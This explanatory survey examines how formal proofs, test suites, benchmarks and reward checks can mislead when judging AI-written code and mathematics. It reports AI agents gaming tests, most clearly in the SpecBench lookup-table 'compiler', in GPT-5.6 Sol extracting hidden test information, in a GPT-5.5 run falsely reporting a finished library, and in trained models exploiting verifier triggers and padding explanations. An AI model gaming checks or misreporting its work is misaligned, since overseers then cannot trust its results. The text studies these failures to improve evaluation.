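To look for errors, the team gave GPT-6 Astra several hours to prove a stronger theorem that they thought was out of reach, or to refute one of the then 48 borrowed results. The model failed to prove the theorem but found that two of the borrowed results were false as stated in Lean. One faithfully translated a mistake in the literature, and the other was a mistranslation. The team corrected both and then proved many of the other borrowed results in Lean. They describe the formalisation as strong evidence that complements their own review but does not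 replace it, and estimate that 40 to 50 of the definitions would still take significant work to verify.

### OpenAI's October 2026 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results have a Lean formalisation. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, a company representative told Retraction Watch that OpenAI had published about half of the results without full verification.

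OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. The kernel would normally catch a sign error in a formalised argument, so these manuscripts probably had no complete Lean proof, although the press reports don't settle this. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* lists changes to proofs, statements and hypotheses among the revisions, and the kernel would not necessarily catch a wrong hypothesis.

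The press reports mention no independent check that the formal statements match the claims in the manuscripts. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that the group of mathematicians OpenAI consulted on the release has not endorsed the results. Lean checks the proof steps of the formalised results, so reviewers can begin with the statements, definitions and assumptions. They still have to check the whole argument for results that have not been formalised.

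## Test suites for software

A test suite covers only the inputs somebody chose, whereas a Lean proof covers every input that satisfies the theorem's hypotheses. Tests take much less work to write than proofs, so developers rely on them for most software, including the code that AI agents produce. A pass can mislead because the suite has too few tests, some of its tests are wrong, or the tests run on something other than what the user asked for.

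### What a pass establishes

If a leap-year function passes tests on 1900, 2023 and 2024, the developer knows only that it is right about those three years. A function that follows the rule "divisible by four but not by 100" would also pass, although it is wrong about 2000.

The developer can draw conclusions about untested years only by assuming that the function treats similar inputs alike. That assumption is reasonable if the author was trying to implement the rule, but less so if an optimiser tried many versions and kept one because it passed, since a version that handles only the tested years would also have passed.

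An assertion is the line of a test that compares the actual result with the expected one. A test without an assertion still runs the code, but it normally fails only if the code crashes or takes too long. Otherwise it is listed as passing.

### Tests that agents write

Coding agents often write the tests for their own code. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim, 2026) examined 86,156 changes to test files from 33,596 pull requests (proposed changes to a project) by five coding agents. A program searched for assertions in the lines each agent had added. In 80.2 per cent of the test-file changes, it found no assertion or only a weak one, such as a check that a result exists. Strong assertions included comparisons with an expected value and checks that the code raises the right error.

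The 80.2 per cent figure probably overstates the problem. If an agent renames a variable in a file that already has good assertions, the change counts as weak because it adds no new ones. A plain true-or-false assertion also counts as weak, even though a test of a leap-year function needs nothing more. Newly created files are a fairer sample because the agent wrote everything in them. Among these, the share with strong assertions ranged from 18 per cent for OpenAI Codex to 67 per cent for Claude Code. The agents in the sample were active between December 2024 and July 2025, so newer ones may do better.

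A strong assertion can still be wrong. Banik and colleagues cite controlled experiments in which language models often wrote assertions that recorded what a program did rather than what it should have done. Such a test, like the holding-pattern test in the air traffic control simulator, can pass when the code is wrong.

### EvalPlus

When a suite has too few tests, developers can generate more. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) introduced EvalPlus, which creates new test inputs both with a language model and by altering existing inputs. Its developers used it to add tests to HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python functions. The survey *Evaluating Large Language Models* (2023) reports an 81-fold increase in tests. The larger suite exposed a significant amount of wrong code that had passed the original one.

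A version of the new suite 47 times smaller was about as effective. By these figures, it has less than twice as many tests as the original HumanEval, so most of the benefit came from choosing better inputs rather than adding more.

### Single features and combinations

A database or a compiler has many features that must work together, and nobody can test every combination. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how much tests of single features overstate the quality of such programs. The benchmark's 30 tasks range from a JSON parser (about 1,500 lines in the reference version) to an operating-system kernel (about 110,000 lines).

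For each task, the agent receives a written specification and a visible test suite, which it runs repeatedly as it improves its code. The visible tests check features one at a time, while a held-out suite, which the agent never sees, checks them in combination. In the database task, for example, the visible tests separately join two tables, group rows and filter the groups, while a held-out test may do all three in one query. The specification requires these combinations, and the reference version passes both suites.

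For a program *c*, let *s*<sub>val</sub> be the share of visible tests it passes and *s*<sub>test</sub> the share of held-out tests. The gap is

$$\Delta(c) = s_{\text{val}}(c) - s_{\text{test}}(c)$$

One agent built a database that passed every visible test but only 35 per cent of the held-out ones. The agent had written separate code for each feature, and the grouping code could not find columns that came from a join.

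Nearly all the models did well on the visible tests, but their held-out scores differed widely. The largest gap between the two scores was 21 points for tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points for tasks over 25,000 lines. The 90th-percentile gap, which only one run in ten exceeds, grew by 27 or 28 points (the paper gives both figures) for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference version.

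However, length explains only about a fifth of the variation (*R*² = 0.21), so a developer could not use it to predict the gap on a particular project. Nearly all of the largest programs are also in C and most of the smallest are in Python, so programming language may account for some of the trend.

Giving agents more attempts didn't reliably close the gap. Zhao and colleagues tried three search strategies, which differ in how they choose the version to improve next. The typical gap stayed above zero throughout, and the worst gaps often grew as the search went on.

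An earlier study by the same team, published with *SpecBench*, found a similar pattern when agents tried to speed up 43 routines for graphics processors. The public score measured the speed of the routine alone, and the private score measured how fast a whole model trained when it used the routine. The share of tasks with a public improvement was higher than the share with a private one by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and 57.8 after 100. Some of this gap may not be gaming, because a faster routine may make little difference if most of the training time goes to other work.

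The clearest case of gaming came from the C compiler task. An agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the correct outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its own "compiler" recognised each program and returned the stored output. It passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the held-out ones. The search procedure selected the table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

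### Does the gap measure gaming?

Zhao and colleagues call this difference the "reward hacking gap" and treat any positive value as a sign that the agent gamed the visible tests. But an agent of limited ability would also produce a positive gap without gaming the tests, because combining features is harder than implementing them separately.

Suppose an agent gets every feature to work alone, and any two of its features work together 90 per cent of the time. A query that joins, groups and filters involves three pairs of features. If the pairs fail independently, the query works 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 per cent, of the time. If the visible tests check features alone and the held-out tests use queries like this one, the agent passes all of the visible tests and about 73 per cent of the held-out ones. The gap is about 27 points, even though the agent hasn't gamed the tests.

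Several of the paper's results fit this explanation:

- Weaker models had larger gaps than stronger ones, although their visible scores were similar. This is what one would expect if the gap partly measured ability.
- When the researchers inspected the programs, they found that deliberate exploits like the lookup table were rare. Far more programs had features that failed to work together or missed unusual cases.
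- Adding combinations to the visible tests had mixed effects. The gap for one database task fell from 35 points to 9, but the gap for the C compiler rose by 25 points, and on several tasks it barely changed. The researchers suggest that some combinations were simply too difficult for the agents.

A small gap doesn't necessarily mean that a program works, either. Some C compilers in the study had a gap of zero because they didn't work at all and so failed both suites.

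A gap can arise even under close human supervision. Claude's C Compiler is a 186,000-line program that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote with continuous human guidance. Its developers tested it on a suite of over 900 C programs, all of which it handles correctly. On *SpecBench* it passed 97.8 per cent of the visible tests and 83.3 per cent of the held-out ones. In almost all of its failures, the compiler accepted an invalid program, such as one that passes three arguments to a function that takes two, instead of reporting an error. The developers' suite contained only valid programs, so the model could pass it without writing the missing checks.

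The gap is best read as a measure of how much the visible tests overstate a program's quality, whatever the cause. Developers need this information when deciding whether to trust a passing suite. But the gap can't be used to determine how often agents game their tests. To measure that, researchers would need to give the same agent the same task with and without access to the tests.

### Correct fixes that fail

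Tests can also fail code that works. SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark, takes its problems from bugs and feature requests that developers had already resolved in 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives the original description and the code from before the fix, and must write its own fix without seeing the tests. Some tests fail on the old code and should pass on the model's version, and others check that the rest of the program still works.

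These tests usually come from the pull request that fixed the problem. Its author wrote them to check one solution, so they may reject others that work equally well. To reduce such errors, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 problems in 2024 and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of those 500 problems. The model o3 had not solved these 138 consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and serious faults were found in 59.4 per cent of the 138.

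| Fault | Share of the 138 problems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require details of one particular solution | 35.5% | The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the description never mentions |
| Tests cover behaviour that the description omits | 18.8% | The description covers one bug in a function, but the tests cover three |
| Other faults | 5.1% | |

Most of these are specification errors that cause false rejections. The tests run as intended, but they require something the model had no way of knowing.

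The 59.4 per cent figure applies only to OpenAI's sample, which it chose from problems that a model often failed. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the 500 in the benchmark. This choice also made it hard to find tests that accept wrong code, because models tend to pass such tests and those problems are therefore unlikely to be in the sample.

Models sometimes pass faulty tests because they have seen the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the problem description did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the detail that the parameter was added around version 4.1 of the software, so the model was probably drawing on its training data. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a newer one, SWE-bench Pro.

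It later withdrew that recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a similar audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro. An automated filter flagged 286 of them for review. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 to be broken (27.4 per cent of the benchmark), and a separate group of engineers judged 249 to be broken (34.1 per cent). Neither group reviewed the other 445 tasks, so both counts leave out any broken tasks that the filter missed.

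This audit also found tests too weak to reject incomplete fixes. The engineers judged weak tests to be the main fault in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1 per cent for the researchers and their agents. The disagreement suggests that missing tests are hard to notice, even for reviewers looking for them.

The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. Even the lower count of broken tasks leaves only 531 of the 731 sound. A score of 80.3 per cent means passing about 587 tasks, so the best model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. It may have benefited from weak tests, guessed the unstated requirements or remembered the original fix, and the score alone doesn't distinguish these from a genuine solution.

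### A demo that passes and a library that doesn't run

Even correct tests can mislead if they run on the wrong thing. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked coding agents to rebuild an interactive data table from Microsoft's Fluent UI, a collection of web page components. The original uses the React framework, and the agents had to write their version in another framework, Angular, as a library of parts that other developers could reuse.

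The researchers had 222 tests that compared the new table's behaviour with the original's. The tests needed a working web page to click on, so they ran on a small demo application that displayed the table. In a good solution, the demo would call the library, and the tests would check the library through the demo.

They used two versions of GitHub's Copilot agent, one running Claude Opus 4.7 and the other GPT-5.5, under three conditions:

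- **No tests.** The agent had to check its own work and never saw the 222 tests.
- **Tests with a warning.** The agent could run the tests whenever it liked, but its instructions told it to use them "as a development aid, not as the goal".
- **Tests without the warning.** The agent could run the tests, and the researchers removed the warning and some other guidance.

When agents had access, they saw each test's name and whether it passed, but not its code. Each agent did the task three times under each condition, which makes 18 runs.

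The researchers then inspected four parts of each solution: selecting rows, sorting, resizing columns and moving around the table with the keyboard. For each part, they checked whether the demo used the library or had its own copy of the behaviour.

| Condition | Agent | Tests passed, of 222 (three runs) | Parts where the demo bypassed the library, of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tests | Claude Opus 4.7 | 177, 165, 189 | 0, 0, 0 |
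| No tests | GPT-5.5 | 148, 166, 173 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Tests with a warning | Claude Opus 4.7 | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Tests with a warning | GPT-5.5 | 221, 222, 161 | 3, 3, 0 |
| Tests without the warning | Claude Opus 4.7 | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 1, 3 |
| Tests without the warning | GPT-5.5 | 222, 221, 221 | 3, 4, 3 |

Without the tests, the agents delivered real but incomplete libraries. With the tests, almost every run scored 221 or 222, but in seven of the 12 runs the demo bypassed the library for at least one part. The run that scored 161 still fits this pattern, because the agent had access to the tests but never ran them.

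In 12 of the 20 cases of bypassing, the library contained code for the part but the demo never called it. In the other eight, the library had no working code for it. One GPT-5.5 run had only a single file of 1,758 lines and no library directory, yet the agent reported that it had implemented the library and that 222 tests had passed.

To confirm that the code was unused, Ma and colleagues replaced it with code that does nothing (a "no-op") and reran the tests. In one GPT-5.5 run, the demo passed all 29 resizing tests both before and after the change, so the library's resizing code had contributed nothing to the score. When they made the same change in a Claude run whose demo did use the library, 12 of the 29 tests failed. Replacing each of the 12 pieces of unused code never changed the scores, so the tests provide no evidence about whether that code works.

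The tests accurately measured the demo's behaviour, which would have been enough for a developer who wanted only a working demo. But the task was to build a library, and no test checked that the demo used the library.

The tests also did some good. In every run with the warning, Claude's library passed all 222 tests and its demos used the library throughout. Without access to the tests, its libraries passed only 165 to 189. But with access, Claude neglected other things that nobody tested. All three runs without access included the file needed to publish the library and 10 or 11 test files that Claude wrote, while none of the six runs with access included either.

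The study doesn't fully separate the effect of the tests from the effect of having to build a demo. In the runs without access, the agents built no demo, so they had no place to duplicate the library's work. The researchers instead scored each library by writing small applications that called it. A fourth condition, in which agents had to build a demo but had no tests, would show how much the tests themselves contributed. Ma and colleagues answer that such a library always needs an application to run in and that a competent engineer would make the application use it. That is a good reason to call the result a failure, but it doesn't show whether the tests or the demo requirement caused it.

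The evidence also comes from only two agents and one task, with three runs per condition. It shows that this failure can happen under realistic conditions, but not how common it is. The comparison between the two conditions with tests is even weaker, because the researchers changed several instructions between them.

### What maintainers would merge

Maintainers look for many things that tests don't cover, such as readable code and adequate documentation. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, has twice compared test results with human review. Its *Research Update* (2025) covers 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests 38 per cent of the time, but when METR's staff reviewed 15 of its solutions, none was ready to merge.

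Four of those 15 had passed all the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own. Three had poor documentation, three had problems with formatting or types, and one did not implement the main function correctly. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing solution ready to merge. The original developers had taken 1.3 hours on average to do a task from scratch, so the agent's work could still have been useful.

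For a larger study, METR (2026) recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written solutions to 95 problems without being told whether a person or a model had written the code. They also reviewed 47 human solutions that the projects had originally merged, and accepted only 68 per cent of them.

That 68 per cent is a useful baseline because it shows how often maintainers reject code that was once good enough. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this baseline, so a model whose solutions the maintainers accepted 34 per cent of the time would score 50 per cent. The adjusted scores were still about 24 points lower on average than the models' scores on the automated tests. Roughly half of the solutions that passed the tests would not have been merged.

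Some of the rejections were for poor style or ignoring a project's conventions. Others were for more serious faults, such as breaking other code or not fixing the reported problem.

METR also had maintainers look at 31 solutions that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems. They would have merged a failing solution for only one of those problems. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit, which found many tests that reject correct code, but the two studies used different standards. OpenAI's engineers judged whether the tests were fair, while METR's maintainers judged whether the whole solution was fit to merge. A maintainer may reject a working fix for poor style, and METR's method would then count the test's rejection as justified. OpenAI also concentrated on the problems that were hardest for its model.

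METR does not conclude that agents cannot write code that maintainers would accept. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer usually revises a pull request after review. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the size of the difference may have changed since.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the cost of cheating

A model can also pass by attacking the test environment. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it counted a run as cheating if the model exploited bugs in the environment or used a strategy the task disallowed. In one task, the model included code in its intermediate submissions designed to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic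 agent software.

METR was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The estimate depended mostly on how METR scored the cheating.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
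| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

How cheating runs are scored can change a model's estimated horizon, which is the task length at which its success rate falls to 50 per cent. Suppose a model attempts a 20-hour task ten times, and it succeeds honestly twice, fails three times and cheats five times. Its success rate is 20 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 40 per cent (two in five) if the cheating runs are left out, and 70 per cent if they count as successes. This one task would suggest a horizon below 20 hours under the first two rules and above 20 hours under the third.

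None of the three rules measures what the model could have done honestly. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model would have failed without it, which may be too harsh. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Leaving out the cheating runs assumes that the model cheats equally often on tasks it could solve and tasks it couldn't, and it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

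METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It adds that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats. To judge GPT-5.6 Sol's ability, METR relied instead on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that the model was not significantly ahead of other leading models at software and research tasks. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the published evaluation, but METR says this did not change its conclusions.

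## What a model learns from an imperfect check

When a model exploits a check during an evaluation, it makes the result unreliable. During training, the reward also makes the model more likely to exploit the check again. The harm depends largely on whether the check's errors are random. A model usually still learns the task despite random errors, only more slowly, but if some feature of an answer reliably causes errors, the model may learn to produce that feature instead of learning the task.

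### One wrong answer in a group of eight

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) compares each response with the others that the model wrote for the same prompt. Suppose a model writes eight answers, two of them correct, and the check accepts both of these and one of the six wrong ones. The mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.484, so the advantages of an accepted and a rejected answer are

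$$\frac{1-0.375}{0.484}\approx +1.29 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{0-0.375}{0.484}\approx -0.77$$

Training therefore reinforces the wrong answer just as strongly as each correct one. The table compares this case with a perfect check and with a check that rejects one of the correct answers.

| What the check does | One correct answer | The other correct answer | One wrong answer | The other five wrong answers |
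|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistake | +1.73 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Accepts one wrong answer | +1.29 | +1.29 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| Rejects one correct answer | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 | −0.38 |

If the check wrongly rejects one of the two correct answers, training discourages that answer but encourages the other more strongly. A wrong answer that the check accepts receives a third of the total encouragement.

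### Random errors and the J index

If a check makes mistakes at random, they partly cancel out over many groups. Let ρ⁺ again be the share of wrong answers that the check accepts and ρ⁻ the share of correct answers that it rejects. A correct answer earns an average reward of 1 − ρ⁻, and a wrong one earns ρ⁺. GRPO subtracts the group's mean, so only the difference between these averages affects the direction of learning:

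$$J = (1-\rho^-) - \rho^+ = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

Statisticians call this quantity Youden's index. A check that accepts 30 per cent of wrong answers and rejects 20 per cent of correct ones has a *J* of 0.5.

*Rate or Fate?* uses *J* to predict how training will go. Let *b* be the probability that the model answers a question wrongly, η the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. In the simplest version of the theory, *b* changes at the rate

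$$\frac{db}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,b^2(1-b)^2$$

As long as the model gives both right and wrong answers, every factor except *J* is positive, so the sign of *J* determines the direction of training. If *J* is positive, wrong answers become rarer. If it is zero, training favours neither right nor wrong answers, and if it is negative, wrong answers eventually replace right ones. The theory also predicts that a check with a positive *J*, however many random errors it makes, eventually produces the same accuracy as a perfect check.

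The researchers tested this by training a three-billion-parameter model on Python tasks and randomly changing the verdicts. The model solved about 12.8 per cent of the validation tasks before training.

| *J* | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Tasks solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
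| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

Each result is in the predicted direction. But none of the runs with random errors had caught up with the perfect check after 1,410 steps, so the claim about final accuracy remains untested.

False acceptances did more harm than false rejections when *J* was 0.3 for both. The equation above explains this result early in training, when about 13 per cent of answers are correct. Accepting 70 per cent of the wrong answers then makes σ more than twice as large as rejecting 70 per cent of the correct ones does, and a larger σ slows learning. The paper links the result to its formulas for late training, but those predict the opposite, that training converges faster with a check that never rejects correct answers.

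### When a model can trigger the error

A check's errors are random if it is equally likely to misjudge any wrong answer, and equally likely to misjudge any correct one. They are systematic if the chance of error also depends on another property of the answer, such as its format or whether it contains a particular word.

Suppose two checks accept every correct answer and 5 per cent of wrong ones, so both start with a *J* of 0.95. The first accepts wrong answers at random, and the second accepts any answer containing a certain phrase. With the first check, the model can earn more reward only by being right more often. With the second, it can also earn more by writing the phrase every time, which raises the false-acceptance rate to 100 per cent and lowers *J* to 0. This false acceptance is exploitable because the model can produce the phrase often enough for training to reinforce it.

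In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) deliberately added such errors to a perfect check. They trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can always compute correctly.

| Error added to the check | Accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B | Accuracy of OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
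| Rejects correct answers that use a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The Qwen model began each of these separate training runs at 20.6 per cent. Training with the "python" check left it far below that, while training with the perfect check raised it to 85.6 per cent.

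The researchers distinguish three outcomes. Random errors and the formatting error mostly delayed learning, and the model then reached similar accuracy. With the "Certainly" check, accuracy rose and then plateaued. Once nearly every answer contained the word and so earned the reward, the model had little left to learn from. With the "python" check, accuracy collapsed.

The two words had such different effects because the model answered differently with each. It started with "Certainly" and then mostly did the arithmetic correctly, but with "python" it wrote something that looked like code and then made up the program's output. In one example it gave −33.054 when the correct answer was 79.637.

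Egashira and colleagues measured this difference with what they call conditional advantage. For a given phrase, it is the average advantage that responses containing the phrase would receive from a perfect check. It is positive if those responses tend to be better than the others. They then used many three-word phrases as triggers, including these four:

| Trigger phrase | Responses containing it before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
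|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Phrases that correlated with good answers led to plateaus. Phrases that correlated with bad answers caused a collapse if they were common at first, but did little harm if rare. The phrase "reason step by" came from the prompt, and the model learned to repeat the prompt over and over without answering.

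A stronger check can make training worse. The check that accepted answers close to the right value allowed them to be above or below it. When the researchers allowed errors in only one direction, the check accepted fewer wrong answers, but the models ended up less accurate, probably because they learned to guess too high or too low.

Models learned to get around false rejections much more easily. A check that rejected every answer in English gave almost no reward at first, but the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. The OLMo model instead evaded the language detector by inserting repeated English words.

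A systematic error also does no harm if the model never triggers it. One model that had already learned to follow instructions never wrote "python" during training, so it learned normally. In another experiment, the error occurred only half the times the word appeared, and the models did not exploit it.

The same pattern appeared with other training algorithms and with a 32-billion-parameter model. But all these experiments used one arithmetic task and errors the researchers designed, so they don't show how often real checks contain such triggers.

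### Listing cases instead of stating a rule

Some checks can be exploited because of what they measure. In one kind of logic puzzle, a model sees descriptions of trains, some going east and some west, and must find a rule that separates them, such as "a train goes east if it carries a red car". Many rules may be correct, so a simple check applies the submitted rule to the trains and compares its answers with the correct directions. A model can pass this check by listing each train's direction, as in "train 0 goes east, train 1 goes west", without finding a rule.

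In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) detected such lists by renaming the trains and cars while leaving their properties unchanged. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list of names does not.

In one experiment, researchers trained two copies of a seven-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model, one with the label check as its reward and the other with the renaming check. For about 250 steps, the model trained with the label check scored about equally well under both checks. After that, its label score kept rising while its renaming score levelled off, and by step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points out of 10. The model trained with the renaming check developed almost no gap. Since the runs differed only in the reward, this is good evidence that training with the label check caused the gap.

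Helff and colleagues also gave 1,000 puzzles to models that others had trained. On 368 of them, including 184 of the 250 hardest, GPT-5 nano gave an answer that passed the label check but failed after renaming. GPT-5 did so on only 4. For GPT-5 mini, the number rose from 0 at low reasoning effort to more than 80 at high effort. Some answers put the list in the form of a rule, such as "a train goes east if it has car 0_1 or car 10_1".

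The researchers attribute the shortcuts to RLVR because the models they believe had no such training produced none. This comparison is weaker evidence than the training experiment, because OpenAI has not disclosed enough to confirm which of its models had RLVR. Two OLMo 3 models that had RLVR also produced no shortcuts, though a later version with more RLVR produced 13.

### Explanations padded with irrelevant reasons

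It is usually hard to measure how far a reward departs from true quality, because nobody can compute true quality for every output. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built a task where a program can compute it. A list of rules allows or blocks an AI agent's action according to ten features, such as the tool, the destination and the user's role. The model must explain the decision by citing the features that caused it. There are only 124,416 combinations of feature values, so a program can work out exactly which features caused each decision.

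Suppose the rules block a message because it contains personal data, goes to an outside address and comes from a user with low authorisation. A good explanation cites those three features. One imperfect check tests only whether the cited features are enough to determine the decision. An explanation that cites all ten features also passes, because no uncited feature is left that could change the decision.

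The researchers trained four-billion-parameter models with different checks while the exact program scored every output. Before training, the true score was 0.731 out of 1.

| Check used as the reward | Final score from that check | Final true score |
|---|---|---|
| Exact score | 0.871 | 0.871 |
| Are the cited features enough to determine the decision? | 0.940 | 0.667 |
| Does the explanation include the features that matter? | 0.974 | 0.692 |
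| Is the decision itself correct? | 1.000 | 0.714 |

The two middle checks don't penalise irrelevant features, so the models learned to pad their explanations. In one late example the model cited eight features when only three mattered. The explanations didn't become unusually long, so a limit on length would not have caught this.

Checking only the decision caused a different problem, because the model could already make the right decision and nearly all its responses passed from the start. In 137 of 150 steps, every response in a group received the same reward, so the model learned nothing.

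Arunkumar and colleagues also measured, before training, how often each check preferred the worse of two explanations. The check for sufficient features did so 21 per cent of the time and a check with heavy random noise 31 per cent, yet only the check for sufficient features taught the model to pad. The random noise weakened what the model learned without giving it a behaviour to exploit. The check for sufficient features also lowered the true score in all ten replication runs, by a clear margin in seven, but the size of the loss varied and the researchers could not explain why.

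### The leaky-tests experiment

Real test suites can reward many wrong programs without noticeably harming the model. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* reports an experiment that compared two sets of tests for 250 short Python tasks from the MBPP benchmark. The researcher fixed the main predictions and analysis before collecting the data. The original, "leaky" set had about three tests per task, and the "hardened" set had about 105 different tests. A 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder trained for 400 steps in each of five pairs of runs, and the runs in each pair differed only in the tests.

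By the end of training, the reward was 8.37 points higher with the leaky tests than with the hardened ones. On 292 tasks that neither set of models had trained on, the models trained with hardened tests scored only 0.20 points higher. The upper limit of that estimate was 0.75 points, half the 1.5 points the researcher had chosen in advance as an important difference.

The leaky tests rewarded bad code. On the 77 tasks that an audit had flagged before training, 45.9 per cent of the rewarded programs failed the hardened tests, compared with 2.1 per cent on the other tasks. Some of these failures were caused by faults in the hardened tests. The researcher examined all 2,821 programs that failed and judged 48 per cent to be genuinely wrong.

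The model doesn't seem to have learned to exploit the tests. The share of rewarded programs that failed the hardened tests did not grow during training, and the untrained model already made the same mistakes. The 55 wrong programs from the largest source were all different, and a search found no deliberate cheating.

One likely reason is that no single behaviour triggered these errors across tasks. A model can write "python" in answer to any sum, but a program that wrongly passes three weak tests on one task usually won't help with another. To exploit these errors, the model would have to learn a separate mistake for each task.

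The experiment has limits. Both versions gained only 2.3 to 2.9 points on unseen MBPP tasks, so a loss of 0.75 points would still be a sizeable part of the gain from training. Two other models, with 1 and 1.3 billion parameters, also showed no important difference, but larger models or longer training might. The hardened version finished 1.6 points ahead on unseen tasks whose original tests were weak, which is a hint of harm, but five tasks accounted for most of that difference and the other two models did not clearly reproduce it.

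### "Good enough" or "destructive"?

In their survey, Gupta and Joshi compared published studies of how much error training can tolerate and found that they had mostly tested different kinds of error. The studies seem to disagree, since some conclude that an imperfect check is good enough and one concludes that noisy data is destructive.

The reassuring results come from random changes to the rewards. In one study, researchers reversed the rewards on 40 per cent of questions, and a Qwen model's score on a mathematics benchmark still rose from 4.8 to 72.0 per cent, compared with 75.9 per cent without errors. The researchers who called noise destructive used an answer key containing wrong answers that the model tended to give.

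Suppose the correct answer to a question is 12, but the model often answers 14. If a check reverses 20 per cent of its verdicts at random, 12 is four times as likely to earn a reward as 14. If instead the answer key lists 14, then 14 always earns the reward and 12 never does, so *J* is negative for that question, even if it is positive on average across the whole set.

The studies' conclusions differ more than the losses they measured. Wrong answer keys of this kind lowered scores by 1.5 points on average when they affected 10 per cent of questions, and by 9.8 points when they affected all of them. Reversing 40 per cent of rewards lowered scores by 3.8 points. These numbers are only roughly comparable because the studies used different models and benchmarks, but part of the disagreement is about how large a loss is acceptable.

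Random errors are not always harmless either. A Llama model collapsed when researchers reversed 30 per cent of its rewards, although *J* was still 0.4. In another study, random errors lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model. The researchers in that study penalised each model for moving away from its starting point, and *Rate or Fate?* predicts that, with such a penalty, accuracy settles at a level that depends on *J*. If so, more training would not recover the whole loss.

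An improvement in accuracy doesn't prove that the check was informative. When researchers gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B random rewards, its score on a mathematics benchmark rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. Qwen2.5-Math may have seen the benchmark before, because it could fill in the rest of more than half of the problems when given the first 60 per cent of their text. The training algorithm may also have strengthened useful habits that the model already had. Researchers have not settled which explanation is right.

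### Which checks wrongly accept and which wrongly reject

Gupta and Joshi also compared the mistakes that different checks make on fixed sets of answers.

| Check | More common mistake | Example from the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Rules that compare final answers | Rejecting correct answers | Rejected 10.4% of correct mathematical answers and accepted no wrong ones |
| Existing test suites | Accepting wrong programs | With one attempt per task, an attacker got a known wrong fix accepted on 18.4% of sampled tasks |
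| Repair tests written by a language model | Rejecting correct programs | 61.9% were faulty and rejected the reference solution |
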